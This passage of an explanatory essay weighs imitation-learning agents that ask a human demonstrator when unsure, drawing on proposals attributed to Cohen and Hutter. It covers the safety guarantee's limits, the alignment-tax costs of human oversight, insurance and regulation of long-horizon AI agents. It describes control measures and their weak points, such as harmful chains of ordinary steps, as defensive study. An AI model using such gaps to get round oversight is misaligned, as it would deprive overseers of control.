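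Cohen's imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any top model assigns it, which is zero for a double payment. If the developer penalizes the agent for departing from this imitator instead, the penalty for a double payment is infinite. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose roughly this. The agent may then do only what the demonstrator might do, and someone has to answer when the top models disagree.

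Such an agent could be more useful than a pure imitator. If a clerk sometimes phones a supplier and sometimes doesn't, the agent can learn through reinforcement when a call is worthwhile. It could even combine ordinary steps into a long sequence that the clerk would almost never have followed. This could let it outperform the clerk in some ways, but it weakens the protection against harmful combinations of ordinary steps. The agent still can't take an action that the clerk would never take, even if that action would be an improvement. The method also requires too much computation to run exactly on today's computers, so a developer would have to approximate it, and the proof would no longer apply.

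### Who would pay for a guarantee

AI safety researchers call the extra cost of a safer design its alignment tax. For an imitator with its own demonstrator, the 6 cents per decision is part of that tax. An employer who bears the full cost of mistakes should be willing to pay the 6 cents if the demonstrator prevents more than that in expected harm per decision. The less often the demonstrator prevents a mistake, the larger the prevented mistakes must be to justify the cost.

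| Serious mistakes prevented | Harm per mistake that justifies one demonstrator per imitator | Harm per mistake that justifies one demonstrator per 100 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 decisions | $60 | $0.60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6,000 | $60 |
| 1 in 10 million | $600,000 | $6,000 |

Waiting for the demonstrator's answers also adds to the cost. Suppose the imitator asks about one decision in 1,000 and waits an hour for each answer. If an hour's delay costs $60, waiting adds an average of 6 cents per decision. The delay costs almost nothing for an invoice due next month, but for a trading program that loses $10,000 by waiting an hour, it adds $10 per decision, which is more than any plausible improvement in safety would be worth.

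An imitator therefore suits work in which mistakes are serious and some delay is acceptable, such as approving large payments, changing pension records or releasing an update to a million medical devices. Competent human performance is enough for much of this work, so the limit on an imitator's ability matters little.

Companies already pay to keep people on call when a product depends on them, as Waymo does. Anthropic, however, stopped making permission prompts the default once it had evidence that they slowed programmers down and caught few dangerous commands. Buyers seem willing to pay for help that they can see working, but a guarantee against very rare disasters has no visible effect on an ordinary day.

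A company may also care too little about disasters that would bankrupt it. Suppose an autonomous system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year. A demonstrator who prevented it would cost $600,000 a year for ten million decisions, so keeping one would be worth the money to society. But if the company has only $50 million to lose, its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and it saves money by dropping the demonstrator. It would no longer save money if the law made it carry insurance for the full $1 billion, because the insurer would charge about $1 million more a year to cover an autonomous system.

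An insurer might also find an imitator easier to price. Insurers have decades of records on how often human clerks, drivers and physicians cause losses, and Cohen's guarantee ties the imitator's behavior to that of one such human. An autonomous system has no such history, and a new version may behave differently from the one with the good record. An insurer would need about three million disaster-free decisions from each version to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a million per decision.

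But the insurer would have to believe that the guarantee applied. Nobody can check that the true clerk is among the imitator's models, and the old records come from clerks who did the work all day rather than waiting for questions. An insurer would probably rely more on measurable results, such as how many planted forgeries the clerk catches and how quickly the clerk answers. A company could offer the same evidence for an autonomous system that sends its riskiest decisions to a person, so a company using the imitator would have to show that the imitator's choice of questions prevents more losses.

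Restrictions on autonomous systems would help the imitator most. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to limit the spread of AI agents that plan over the long term, and they don't want to delay that effort by adding heavy restrictions on imitators. If a law kept such agents out of accounting, an imitator that costs 16 cents per invoice would be competing with clerks who cost $1, and would easily win against them.

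The regulator would need to tell the two kinds of system apart, which is difficult when developers train nearly every leading model first to imitate and then to earn rewards. The products may look the same, so the regulator would have to inspect how each company trained its model. The rule would also apply only to companies within the regulator's jurisdiction. An imitator that never asks a demonstrator for help would also be legal and would cost 10 cents per invoice, so employers would still have a reason to drop the demonstrator unless the law required one.
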